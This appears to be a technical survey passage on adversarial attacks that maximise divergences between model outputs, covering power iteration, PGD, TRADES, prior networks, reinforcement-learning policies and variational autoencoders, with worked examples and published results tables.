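Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) found in their *Virtual Adversarial Training* experiments that one power iteration was enough. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, had a test error of 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On a smaller network, using random perturbations of the same kind instead of power iteration gave an error of 18.56%, compared with 14.87% for one iteration.

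Besides test error after training, which is indirect evidence of an attack's strength, Miyato and colleagues measured the divergence that the perturbations caused. It rose sharply between zero iterations and one, then levelled off. They inferred that λ₁ was much larger than the second eigenvalue, and cautioned that other models and datasets might need more iterations.

The small number of non-zero eigenvalues probably contributed too. For the ten-class digit classifier, with one eigenvalue of 1, eight of 0.1 and the rest zero, a random d with equal components along all 784 eigenvectors achieves 0.2% of the maximum divergence. Multiplying d by F once removes every component with a zero eigenvalue and raises this to 93%. If the eight smaller eigenvalues shared a different value, the figure after one multiplication would still be at least about 66%.

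The method is still in use. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one power iteration to generate training examples for a network that identifies types of radio signal. According to the paper, random noise is a poor substitute because it is unlikely to align closely with any given direction. In D dimensions, the probability that the cosine of the angle between the noise and that direction exceeds c in absolute value is at most 2exp(−Dc²/2). With 256 input values, the probability that the cosine exceeds 0.2 in absolute value is at most about 1%.

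If the probe size ξ is very small, the probe can change the output probabilities by less than the computer can record, because 32-bit numbers close to 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The measured gradient is then mostly rounding error. Miyato and his co-authors used ξ = 10⁻⁶ throughout, and the method worked.

### PGD from a small random start

PGD performs nearly the same calculation if it starts close to the clean input. From a small δ, its ℓ2 update is

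δ ← P(δ + α · Fδ/‖Fδ‖₂),

where P is the projection and α the step size. If α is much larger than the length of δ, the old perturbation hardly matters, and the result is α times the direction that one power iteration would return. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves a related result for networks that have been replaced by their linear approximation. As the step size of projected gradient ascent goes to infinity, its update becomes exactly that of power iteration.

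The two methods differ after the first step. Virtual adversarial training always computes its gradient at distance ξ from the clean input and scales the perturbation to length ε at the end. PGD computes each new gradient at its current perturbation, so it can change direction if the model behaves differently farther from the clean input.

A very small random start is enough because PGD discards the gradient's length. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes TRADES, a training method that maximises a divergence of this kind in its inner loop. Because the gradient is zero at the clean input, TRADES adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel before the first step. The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.007. The noise's standard deviation is about a thirtieth of the budget, so the first gradient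 is small, but the sign function still moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by 0.007, and five steps in the same direction reach the edge of the budget.

With raw gradient steps, starting from a small perturbation would seriously slow the attack. Near zero, each step multiplies the perturbation's component along the top eigenvector by 1 + αλ₁. With α = 0.1 and λ₁ = 1.07, that component would take about 56 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.3.

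The PyTorch attack library Torchattacks includes this attack as TPGD. It starts from the same noise of 0.001, takes ten steps by default and needs no labels. *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, also uses ten steps to maximise the KL divergence when it runs TRADES.

The uniform random start described earlier also avoids the zero gradient. But with a small start, the first step follows the clean input's Fisher matrix, so a small start matches the spectral attack more closely.

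### The logistic example, in both directions

For the logistic classifier, the gradients of the two log-probabilities are (1 − p)w and −pw, so

F = p(1 − p)wwᵀ = 0.214 × wwᵀ.

The top eigenvector is w divided by its length, (0.894, −0.447), and λ₁ is 0.214 × 5 = 1.07. The other eigenvalue is zero, with eigenvector along (1, 2), because moving in that direction does not change the logit. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the estimated maximum divergence is ½ × 0.09 × 1.07 = 0.048. Miyato and colleagues gave the same formula for logistic regression in 2015.

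If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, and the quadratic estimate is the same for both. The exact divergence is not:

| Direction | Perturbation | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the decision boundary | (−0.268, 0.134) | 0.129 | 0.53 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Away from the boundary | (0.268, −0.134) | 1.471 | 0.81 | 0.048 | 0.044 |

The first perturbation is the one the ℓ2 attack on the label found earlier. The second makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, which also increases the divergence.

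Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, proved that for a logistic classifier and a small enough budget, the direction towards the boundary always gives the larger divergence, unless the input is already on the boundary. The two quadratic terms are equal, so the difference comes from the third-order terms. It is approximately

⅓ p₁p₀(p₁ − p₀)ε³‖w‖³,

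where p₁ is the probability of the predicted class and p₀ that of the other class. Here the formula gives 0.0082, and the exact difference is 0.0079. The model's output is most sensitive near the boundary, where p₁p₀ is largest. Moving towards the boundary makes further changes more effective, while moving away makes them less so.

The random start determines which way PGD goes. From (−0.001, 0.001) the logit falls slightly, so the gradient (q − p)w points towards the boundary, and the attack ends with a divergence of 0.052. From (0.001, 0.001) the logit rises, so the attack goes the opposite way and ends with a divergence of 0.044. From (0.001, 0.002) the logit does not change, so the gradient is again zero. Power iteration depends on its start in the same way, because multiplying by F never reverses the component along the top eigenvector. A single small random start leads to the smaller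 divergence about half the time.

The remedy is to compute the divergence for both u and −u and keep the sign that gives the larger value, as Kim and his co-authors do. This takes only two extra evaluations of the model. Their accuracy comparisons test this change together with other changes to the training method, so they do not show how much it contributes. Tron and colleagues instead choose the sign that most lowers the probability of the original class. This suits an attacker who wants to change the label, but it does not necessarily give the larger divergence.

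In a deep network, the direction with the largest divergence can point away from the boundary. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence's sensitivity to small local fluctuations in the class probabilities. Their proof extends to networks with piecewise linear scores only where following the gradient of the score leads to the boundary.

### When the quadratic approximation fails

The approximation uses only the model's behaviour at the clean input, so it becomes less accurate as the budget grows. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 and no limits on the pixel values, the estimate for the logistic classifier is 0.53 in both directions. The exact divergence is 0.59 towards the boundary and 0.37 away from it.

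Tron and his co-authors describe the one-step spectral attack as very local and argue that it becomes unreliable where the geometry defined by F is strongly curved. They propose using part of the ℓ2 budget to step along the top eigenvector at the clean input, then recomputing the eigenvector at the new point and using the rest of the budget to step along it. On MNIST, this two-step attack changed more labels than the one-step attack at every budget they tested. PGD goes further and recomputes its direction at every step.

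An ℓ∞ budget changes which perturbation is best, even when the quadratic formula is accurate. A quadratic function with no negative eigenvalues reaches its maximum over the ℓ∞ box at one of the box's 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of dimensions, and the signs of the top eigenvector do not always give the best corner. Suppose one eigenvector involves a single pixel and has an eigenvalue of 1, while another is spread evenly over 100 other pixels and has an eigenvalue of 0.5. Under an ℓ2 budget, the first gives twice the estimated divergence of the second. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change all 100 pixels by ε, which gives a perturbation of length 10ε along the second eigenvector. The estimated divergence is then 25ε², compared with 0.5ε² for the single pixel.

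Near the clean input, PGD with very large sign steps replaces δ with ε · sign(Fδ), the ℓ∞ counterpart of power iteration. Under the quadratic approximation, no such step lowers the divergence. The sequence can still settle at a suboptimal corner of the ℓ∞ ball, so restarts remain useful.

The quadratic formula is most misleading for a model with saturated outputs, such as the logistic classifier with its weights multiplied by 100. The largest eigenvalue for this model is about 10⁻³⁰, so the formula predicts a divergence of about 7 × 10⁻³² for an ℓ2 budget of 0.4. The exact divergence is 9.4 when the input moves towards the boundary, because the budget is large enough for the input to cross it.

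A small random start does not help here, because rounding still makes the gradient zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restores the gradient, as it did for attacks on labels, but it also changes the output distributions and therefore the divergence. The attacker can use the divided scores to search for a perturbation, then measure the resulting divergence with the original scores. The attacker must try both signs, because moving away from the boundary leaves the original divergence almost at zero.

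## Which divergence to maximise, and in which direction

For a small enough budget, the choice of divergence hardly affects the perturbation. Forward KL, reverse KL and their average all have the same second-order approximation, ½δᵀFδ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to an even mixture of the two, is approximately a quarter of that. Once the budget is large enough to change the output substantially, maximising different divergences can damage the output in very different ways.

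### One clean output and three perturbed ones

Suppose that the clean output is N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the perturbed output is N(m, s²). Then

forward KL = log s + (1 + m²)/(2s²) − ½

reverse KL = −log s + (s² + m²)/2 − ½.

The table compares a perturbation that makes the output ten times narrower, one that moves its mean by 2, and one that makes it ten times wider. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the clean output is N(0, 1) and the perturbed output is N(m, s²), it is √(m² + (s − 1)²).

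| Measure | Narrower, N(0, 0.1²) | Shifted, N(2, 1) | Wider, N(0, 10²) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 47.2 | 2 | 1.8 | none |
| Reverse KL | 1.8 | 2 | 47.2 | none |
| Average of the two | 24.5 | 2 | 24.5 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.43 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Wasserstein | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | none |
| Difference in means | 0 | 2 | 0 | none |

Forward KL is 47.2 for the narrower output, although the mean is unchanged. With equal standard deviations, the mean would have to move by 9.7 standard deviations to give the same value. If the true value is 1, the clean output gives it a density of 0.24 and the narrower output gives it about 10⁻²¹. This false confidence would seriously mislead anyone who relies on the error bars, but it makes no difference to someone who uses only the mean.

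An attacker who maximises forward KL gains most by removing probability from outcomes that the clean output made likely. One who maximises reverse KL gains by adding probability where the clean output had almost none, so reverse KL is large when the perturbed output is wider than the clean one. Forward KL also divides the squared shift of the mean by the perturbed variance, whereas reverse KL divides it by the clean variance. An attacker maximising forward KL can therefore make the same shift count a hundred times as much by shrinking the output's width tenfold.

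Averaging the KL divergences in the two directions does not remove this problem, because the larger value dominates the average. Anyone who reports a KL attack on Gaussian outputs should therefore also state how far the mean moved, measured in standard deviations of the clean output, and the ratio between the clean and attacked standard deviations.

For a classifier, reverse KL has an upper limit because the clean probabilities pᵢ stay fixed during the attack. The limit is −log of the smallest pᵢ, which the attacker reaches by moving all the probability to the class that was least likely. Suppose the clean output is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Changing it to (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) gives a forward KL of 2.4 and a reverse KL of 2.1. Changing it to (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) raises the forward KL only to 2.8 but nearly doubles the reverse KL, to 4.1. The forward KL changes little because it depends mainly on how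 much probability the most likely class loses, which is the same in both cases, while the reverse KL depends strongly on which class gains that probability.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the outcomes are, which KL ignores. That suits physical quantities, but the result depends on their units, so converting metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100. For class labels, it requires first choosing a distance between each pair of classes, such as "cat" and "truck".

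Distances between moments, such as means and standard deviations, are easy to compute and interpret, but they miss any change to a distribution that leaves those moments the same. For example, an attack could split N(0, 1) into two narrow peaks near −1 and 1 without changing the mean or the standard deviation.

### When the distributions barely overlap

For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 10 apart, the KL divergence is 50 in either direction and rises by about 10 for each further unit of separation. The Wasserstein distance is 10 and rises by 1 per unit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is already within a millionth of its maximum, and its gradient with respect to the separation is about 0.000002.

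PGD can still use such a small gradient, unless it is mostly rounding error or sampling noise. Losing the gradient may not matter much for an untargeted attack, since the outputs already have almost nothing in common. A targeted attack often starts with an output that has almost nothing in common with the target, and it needs a usable gradient to bring the two closer.

KL also fails when the outputs are uniform distributions over separate intervals, because it is infinite in both directions and gives the attacker no usable gradient. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2, so its gradient is zero. Only the Wasserstein distance and the difference in means still have a gradient the attacker can follow.

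An unbounded measure also makes averages over a test set hard to interpret. If 99 inputs have a divergence of 0.1 and one has a divergence of 1,000, the mean is 10.1, which is far from every individual value. The median and the largest value are more informative.

### Aiming for a chosen distribution

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output distribution t and minimises its divergence from the model's output:

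minimise D(t ‖ p(·|x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

When t is one-hot, this is the targeted cross-entropy attack on a label. The gradient at the clean input is usually nonzero because the clean output differs from the target, so the attack can start there without a random perturbation. Success is also easier to define, since a divergence of zero means the model's output is exactly t.

The direction also matters when minimising the divergence, but it has the opposite effect. Suppose the target t has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's output q must be a single Gaussian. The Gaussian that minimises D(t‖q) has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so it covers both peaks. Minimising D(q‖t) leads to a Gaussian that closely fits one peak and gives the other almost no probability.

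For classifiers, D(t‖q) also has the more useful gradient. The derivative of D(t‖q) with respect to the score of class i is qᵢ − tᵢ, which stays large while the model confidently predicts something other than the target. The derivative of D(q‖t) is qᵢ(log(qᵢ/tᵢ) − D(q‖t)), which vanishes as q approaches a one-hot distribution. If the model returns (0.9999, 0.0001) and the target is (0.01, 0.99), the derivative with respect to the first class's score is 0.99 for D(t‖q) and 0.0014 for D(q‖t).

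### Targeting a distribution over distributions

A prior network is a classifier that represents uncertainty about its class probabilities. It outputs a positive number for each class, called a concentration. The concentrations define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Dividing each concentration by their sum gives the predicted class probabilities, and a larger sum means less uncertainty about these probabilities.

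In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) used this uncertainty to detect adversarial images, so an attacker has to change the predicted class while keeping the uncertainty normal. To do both, their attacks used a target made by rearranging the clean output so that the second most likely class came first. One attack rearranged the class probabilities and minimised the KL divergence from them to the network's prediction. The other rearranged the Dirichlet concentrations and minimised the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet distribution to the predicted one. Both used PGD with momentum.

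On CIFAR-10, the attack on class probabilities was better than the Dirichlet attack both at changing the class and at evading detection. Malinin and Gales suggest that Dirichlet distributions concentrated on different classes have limited common support, which could make the divergence between them harder to minimise. The Dirichlet attack still seems the better match for the attacker's goal, because the detector's uncertainty score depends on the whole Dirichlet distribution and the class probabilities determine only part of it.

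The difference can be large, as in a three-class example where the network's concentrations are (101, 1, 1) and the target's are (1, 101, 1). The KL divergence is 4.5 between the class probabilities and 519 between the Dirichlet distributions. The second value is large because the Dirichlet distributions barely overlap, but it is finite because both give some density to every list of positive probabilities.

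The gradients in this example suggest a related explanation. The network computes each concentration as the exponential of a score. When the loss compares class probabilities, it pushes the first score down and the second up with equal strength, 0.97 each. When it compares Dirichlet distributions, it pushes the first score down with strength 524 and the second up with strength 5.2. Following the Dirichlet gradient therefore mostly lowers the network's overall confidence, and the detector flags low confidence.

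In the main experiments, the attack on class probabilities succeeded far less often against adversarially trained prior networks than against the other models. Malinin and Gales counted an attack as successful only if it changed the class and evaded detection. They set the detector's threshold so that it missed attacks that changed the class as often as it rejected clean images. After 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 0.25 against the prior networks and 0.5, the maximum on this measure, against the others. The prior networks' advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. These results are from 2019 and cover a narrow set of attacks, so a stronger adaptive attack might do better.

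### TRADES: comparing with the clean prediction

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* derives the TRADES training method by writing the robust error as the sum of two error rates. The first is the fraction of clean inputs that the classifier misclassifies. The second is the fraction that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push them across.

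An example in the paper shows how accuracy on clean inputs can conflict with robustness to attack. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error rate.

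TRADES gives each kind of error its own term. For several classes, the loss is

cross-entropy(y, p(·|x)) + β · max over δ of D,

where D is a KL divergence between the outputs for x and x + δ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second rewards answers that stay the same under attack, and β sets the balance. A small β favours the perfect classifier in the example, and a large one favours the constant classifier.

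Sources differ on the direction of this divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as D(perturbed‖clean). *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) puts the clean output first in its formula but the perturbed output first in its pseudocode. PyTorch may cause some of the confusion, because its KL function takes the second distribution as its first argument. Passing the perturbed output first and the clean output second therefore computes the forward KL, D(clean‖perturbed).

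The second term contains no label, so maximising it can lower the label loss when the clean prediction is wrong. Take the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.69, and suppose that the true class is now 0. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, an attack on the label loss raises the probability of class 1 to 0.81 and the loss from 1.17 to 1.68. The strongest KL attack, as before, moves towards the decision boundary, which lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.53 and the label loss to 0.76.

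Training against the KL attack would then penalise the network for changing a wrong prediction, even when the perturbation moves that prediction closer to the correct class. Only the cross-entropy on the clean input would train the network towards the correct class. Adversarial training with the label loss trains it to predict the correct class at the perturbed input as well.

### Separating the attack's loss from the training loss

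A network can train on one loss while the attack maximises another. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested six combinations of training loss and attack loss on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The training attack took ten PGD steps. The table shows robust accuracy against a much stronger set of attacks, which combined Auto-PGD with a targeted attack. The last column is for networks also trained on 500,000 extra images without human labels.

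| Training loss | Loss the attack maximises | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss at the perturbed input | Cross-entropy | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| Label loss at the perturbed input | KL | 88.2% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| Label loss at the perturbed input | Margin loss | 85.1% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.0% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
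| TRADES | KL | 82.7% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| TRADES | Margin loss | 81.6% | 51.3% | 57.8% |

When the network trained on the label loss, replacing the cross-entropy attack with a KL attack raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points. Both changes are consistent with the KL attack sometimes moving misclassified images towards the correct class, but Gowal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

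For TRADES, the results do not show which attack is better. Cross-entropy was 0.9 points ahead without the extra images, and KL was 0.5 points ahead with them. Each figure comes from the better of two training runs, and the standard setup varied by about 0.2 points over ten runs.

Part of TRADES's advantage over label-loss training may come from balancing clean and robust accuracy differently. When Gowal and colleagues trained on the label loss with a budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 51.8%, almost the same as TRADES with the KL attack. But with the extra images, TRADES still led by 0.7 points.

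The margin loss gave the networks with the most misleading accuracy under PGD. Without the extra images, the margin-loss network trained on the label loss had 54.7% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, the highest of the six, but only 48.8% under the stronger attacks. The researchers saw this as a sign of gradient masking. A loss that works well in a final evaluation can therefore be a poor choice for training.

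### When TRADES overstates robustness

TRADES can produce the same problem with its own KL attack. Li and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed, with β = 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Some runs produced networks that looked unusually robust under ten-step PGD but did badly under AutoAttack. The table gives averages over runs, and its last row shows the unstable seeds with the researchers' remedy applied.

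| Runs | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Unstable | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

Anyone who compared these networks by PGD alone would choose the unstable ones. In one unstable run, accuracy was 28.7% under PGD but 12.2% under the gradient-free Square Attack. This gap is a sign of gradient masking.

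The researchers called a run unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. Seven of ten runs were unstable at the default settings, compared with all ten at β = 1 and none at β = 6. Small batches and high learning rates also made instability more common. It was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6.

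Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the opposing effects of the attack, which raises the divergence from the clean output, and the training step, which lowers it. Training can lower the measured divergence by making the network stable, or by making the loss so curved around each image that the attack no longer finds the damaging perturbations. In the unstable runs, training accuracy on attacked images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones, similar to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw with one-step attacks. When instability began, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the weights spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This timing supports the diagnosis but does not prove that the KL term causes the failure.

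To detect the problem, they used a score that estimates how much loss the attack could still gain within the budget:

ε‖g‖₁ − (xₖ − x)·g,

where xₖ is the attacked image after k steps and g is the gradient there. The score is zero if every pixel with a non-zero gradient has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. A high value means that PGD has not converged.

The remedy was based on runs that recovered on their own after a step that briefly lowered their clean training accuracy. When the score passes a threshold, the modified method adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch (one pass through the training data). The noise causes larger errors and so larger changes to the weights, which can move the network out of the region with misleading gradients. The method also excludes epochs with a high score when selecting a network. In the experiments,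 these changes reduced the gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs.

The KL divergence is a late indicator of a similar failure. *SORA* tracked several signals while a network trained on one-step attacks was losing its robustness to PGD. The TRADES divergence responded later than measures of how much the input gradient changes between nearby points.

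### A policy with no correct action

In reinforcement learning, a policy maps an observation of the current state to a distribution over actions. There is usually no label for the correct action, so the attacker again measures the change from the clean output, which here is the policy's action distribution for the true observation.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes what the policy observes but not the actual state of the world. For example, a car might receive a slightly wrong GPS position and steer into a wall. The paper's maximal action difference attack searches the allowed observations for the one that changes the policy's action distribution most. Unlike several earlier attacks, it does not need a critic, a second network that predicts future reward.

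They connected the change in actions to lost reward through total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. From any starting state, the loss in expected reward is at most a constant times the largest total variation that an allowed perturbation can cause. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence also limits the loss.

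The guarantee is weak in practice. The constant is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest possible one-step reward, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the total discounted reward cannot fall by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation is below about 1%. The KL inequality guarantees this only for divergences below about 0.0002.

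For continuous actions such as motor torques, the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained with the algorithm PPO return a Gaussian whose covariance Σ does not depend on the observation. The KL divergence then reduces to

½ Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the change in the mean action. Both directions give the same value, and a large divergence cannot come from false confidence, because the attacker can move only the mean. The value still depends on how much randomness the policy uses. A torque shift of 0.4 gives a divergence of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.2 and 200 if it is 0.02.

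A large change in the actions also does not always reduce the reward. A robot may lose no reward by passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right, while a slight turn at the wrong moment can cause a crash. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore defines the optimal adversary as the one that gives the policy the lowest expected total reward. Finding that adversary requires predicting the later consequences of each action, whereas the KL attack needs only the policy's output for the current observation.

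A divergence of zero also does not mean that a policy is good. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who mixes up the observed states reduces the normally optimal policy's total reward to zero. A policy that chooses its actions at random is unaffected and still earns some reward, but it earns less than the optimal policy when there is no attacker.

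## Attacks on the encoders of variational autoencoders

An attacker who changes the output of the encoder in a variational autoencoder (VAE) can change the image that the decoder reconstructs. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes two people who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender transmits only an image's latent code, and the receiver decodes it. If an attacker gives the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten, the receiver might instead see a request to send money.

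### The divergence between two encoder outputs

The encoder's Gaussian treats the numbers in the latent code as independent, so the KL divergence between two encoder outputs has an exact formula. If the clean input gives number j a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the perturbed input gives it μⱼ′ and σⱼ′, the forward KL is

D = Σⱼ [ (μⱼ′ − μⱼ)²/(2σⱼ′²) + log(σⱼ′/σⱼ) + σⱼ²/(2σⱼ′²) − ½ ].

The first term grows as the attacker moves the means away from their original values. The other three sum to zero when σⱼ′ equals σⱼ and to a positive number otherwise, so any change in the encoder's uncertainty also increases the divergence. The attacker can compute this divergence and its gradient without running the decoder or drawing samples. There is no such formula for encoders that return a flow, and the next section covers divergences that require sampling.

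As with the action distributions in the previous section, a shift in a mean counts most where the standard deviation is small. Training a VAE rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the KL divergence from the encoder's output to a standard Gaussian, called the prior. The penalty pulls the standard deviations of latent numbers that the decoder doesn't need towards 1, so the numbers with small standard deviations are usually the ones that matter for the reconstruction.

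### Matching the code of another image

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to perturb an input image so that a VAE would reconstruct a chosen target image instead. Attacking the decoder's output directly only blurred the reconstruction. They then minimised the KL divergence between the encoder's outputs for the perturbed image and the target image, plus a penalty C‖δ‖ on the size of the perturbation.

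The experiments covered 25 pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 100 values of C for each pair. Small perturbations that would fool a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Larger ones brought the reconstruction closer to the target roughly in proportion to their size, until the latent codes of the attacked and target images matched. A classifier's logits also changed in proportion to the perturbation, but the softmax turned this into a sudden change in probability.

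*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) scores this trade-off by plotting the size of the perturbation against the remaining distance to the target for 51 values of C and measuring the area under the curve. A score near 100 means the attack achieved almost nothing. The table gives averages over 60 image pairs from MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The output attack minimises the ℓ2 distance between the reconstruction and the target image.

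| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, without attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW is a VAE that builds an image in several steps, using an attention mechanism to restrict each step to part of the image. It looks almost immune to the latent attack, but the output attack works much better. Gondim-Ribeiro et al. conclude that the repeated steps and the attention both make DRAW more resistant. Under the output attack, however, the version without attention scored 27 with one step and 26 with 16 steps, so the extra steps alone did not help.

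### Latent, output and classifier attacks compared

Kos and colleagues tested three targeted attacks on a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder also learns to fool a network that looks for fake images:

- The latent attack minimises the ℓ2 distance between the encoder's mean for the perturbed image and a target code.
- The output attack uses the VAE's training loss, but compares the reconstruction with that of the target image.
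- The classifier attack trains a classifier on latent codes, then perturbs the image until this classifier returns the target class.

On MNIST, the classifier attack made the classifier predict the target label every time, reducing its accuracy to 0%. Many reconstructions still did not look like the target digit, so fooling a classifier of latent codes does not guarantee a changed image.

| Attack | Mean ℓ2 size, MNIST | Mean ℓ2 size, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 images, SVHN |
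|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |

The output attack takes at least three times as long as the latent attack because it runs the decoder at every step. The two attacks worked equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. The latent attack's larger perturbations may explain part of this gap. Two of the 12 perturbed SVHN images that Kos and his co-authors examined already looked like zeros before reconstruction.

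They conclude that the latent attack consistently gave the best results, but on CelebA the output attack matched the target faces better, with a mean perturbation of 8.98 compared with 9.78 for the latent attack.

### A penalty or a hard budget

These early attacks penalise the size of the perturbation δ instead of limiting it. Tabacof and colleagues rejected a strict ℓ∞ limit because it left the reconstructions too different from their targets. But with a penalty, the perturbation's size varies between images and between models, which makes robustness hard to compare. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaced the penalty with a strict limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ c. PGD enforces this kind of limit by projection.

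In an untargeted attack, a penalty may not control the size of the perturbation. When Kos and colleagues tried to move the code as far as possible from its clean value, the attack normally failed to produce a reasonable image, because the distance can grow without limit. Suppose that a perturbation of size d moves the code a distance of d² and incurs a penalty of λd. The attack then maximises d² − λd, which is lowest at d = λ/2. An optimiser that starts below that point returns to zero, and one that starts above it continues to the edge of the valid pixel range. No value of λ gives a moderate perturbation, whereas a hard budget of 0.1 limits the perturbation to 0.1.

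### Untargeted attacks within a budget

*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* treats the encoder's mean as linear near the clean image and maximises ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the mean's Jacobian. This attack resembles the one-step spectral attack described earlier but ignores the encoder's standard deviations.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, used PGD to maximise the symmetric KL, the average of the forward and reverse KL. They ran 50 steps from each of ten random starts on 50 images per dataset, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows the similarity between the clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means identical. ColorMNIST contains MNIST digits in seven colours.

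| Dataset | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.36 | 0.19 |

They also tried forward KL, reverse KL and the ℓ2 distance between the means. None of these objectives was consistently better than the others.

The maximum-damage attack, which Camuto and colleagues introduced in 2020, maximises the change in the reconstruction, ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂, where g is the decoder and z and z′ are codes sampled for the clean and perturbed images. This distance measures the damage a user would see, but the attacker must run the decoder at every step and handle random samples. Replacing the samples with the encoder's means removes the randomness. The squared distance then has zero gradient at the clean input, as the KL divergence does, so the attack needs a random start.

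### Whether a large divergence means a damaged image

A small latent KL guarantees similar distributions of reconstructions, because applying the same decoder to both latent distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. By the inequality between KL and total variation given earlier, a latent KL of 0.02 means that the probability of any set of reconstructions changes by at most 10 percentage points. When the KL is 2 or more, the inequality places no limit on this change.

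A large latent KL does not guarantee damage to the decoded image, because smaller standard deviations raise the KL for the same shift in the means without changing the images decoded from those means.

Experiments confirm that the two quantities can move in opposite directions. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* reports targeted attacks on an NVAE trained on CelebA. NVAE is a hierarchical VAE with several levels of latent codes, and the attacks matched the target's codes at a chosen number of the highest levels.

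| Levels attacked | Symmetric KL from the clean code | Similarity to the clean reconstruction | Similarity to the target's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 281 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
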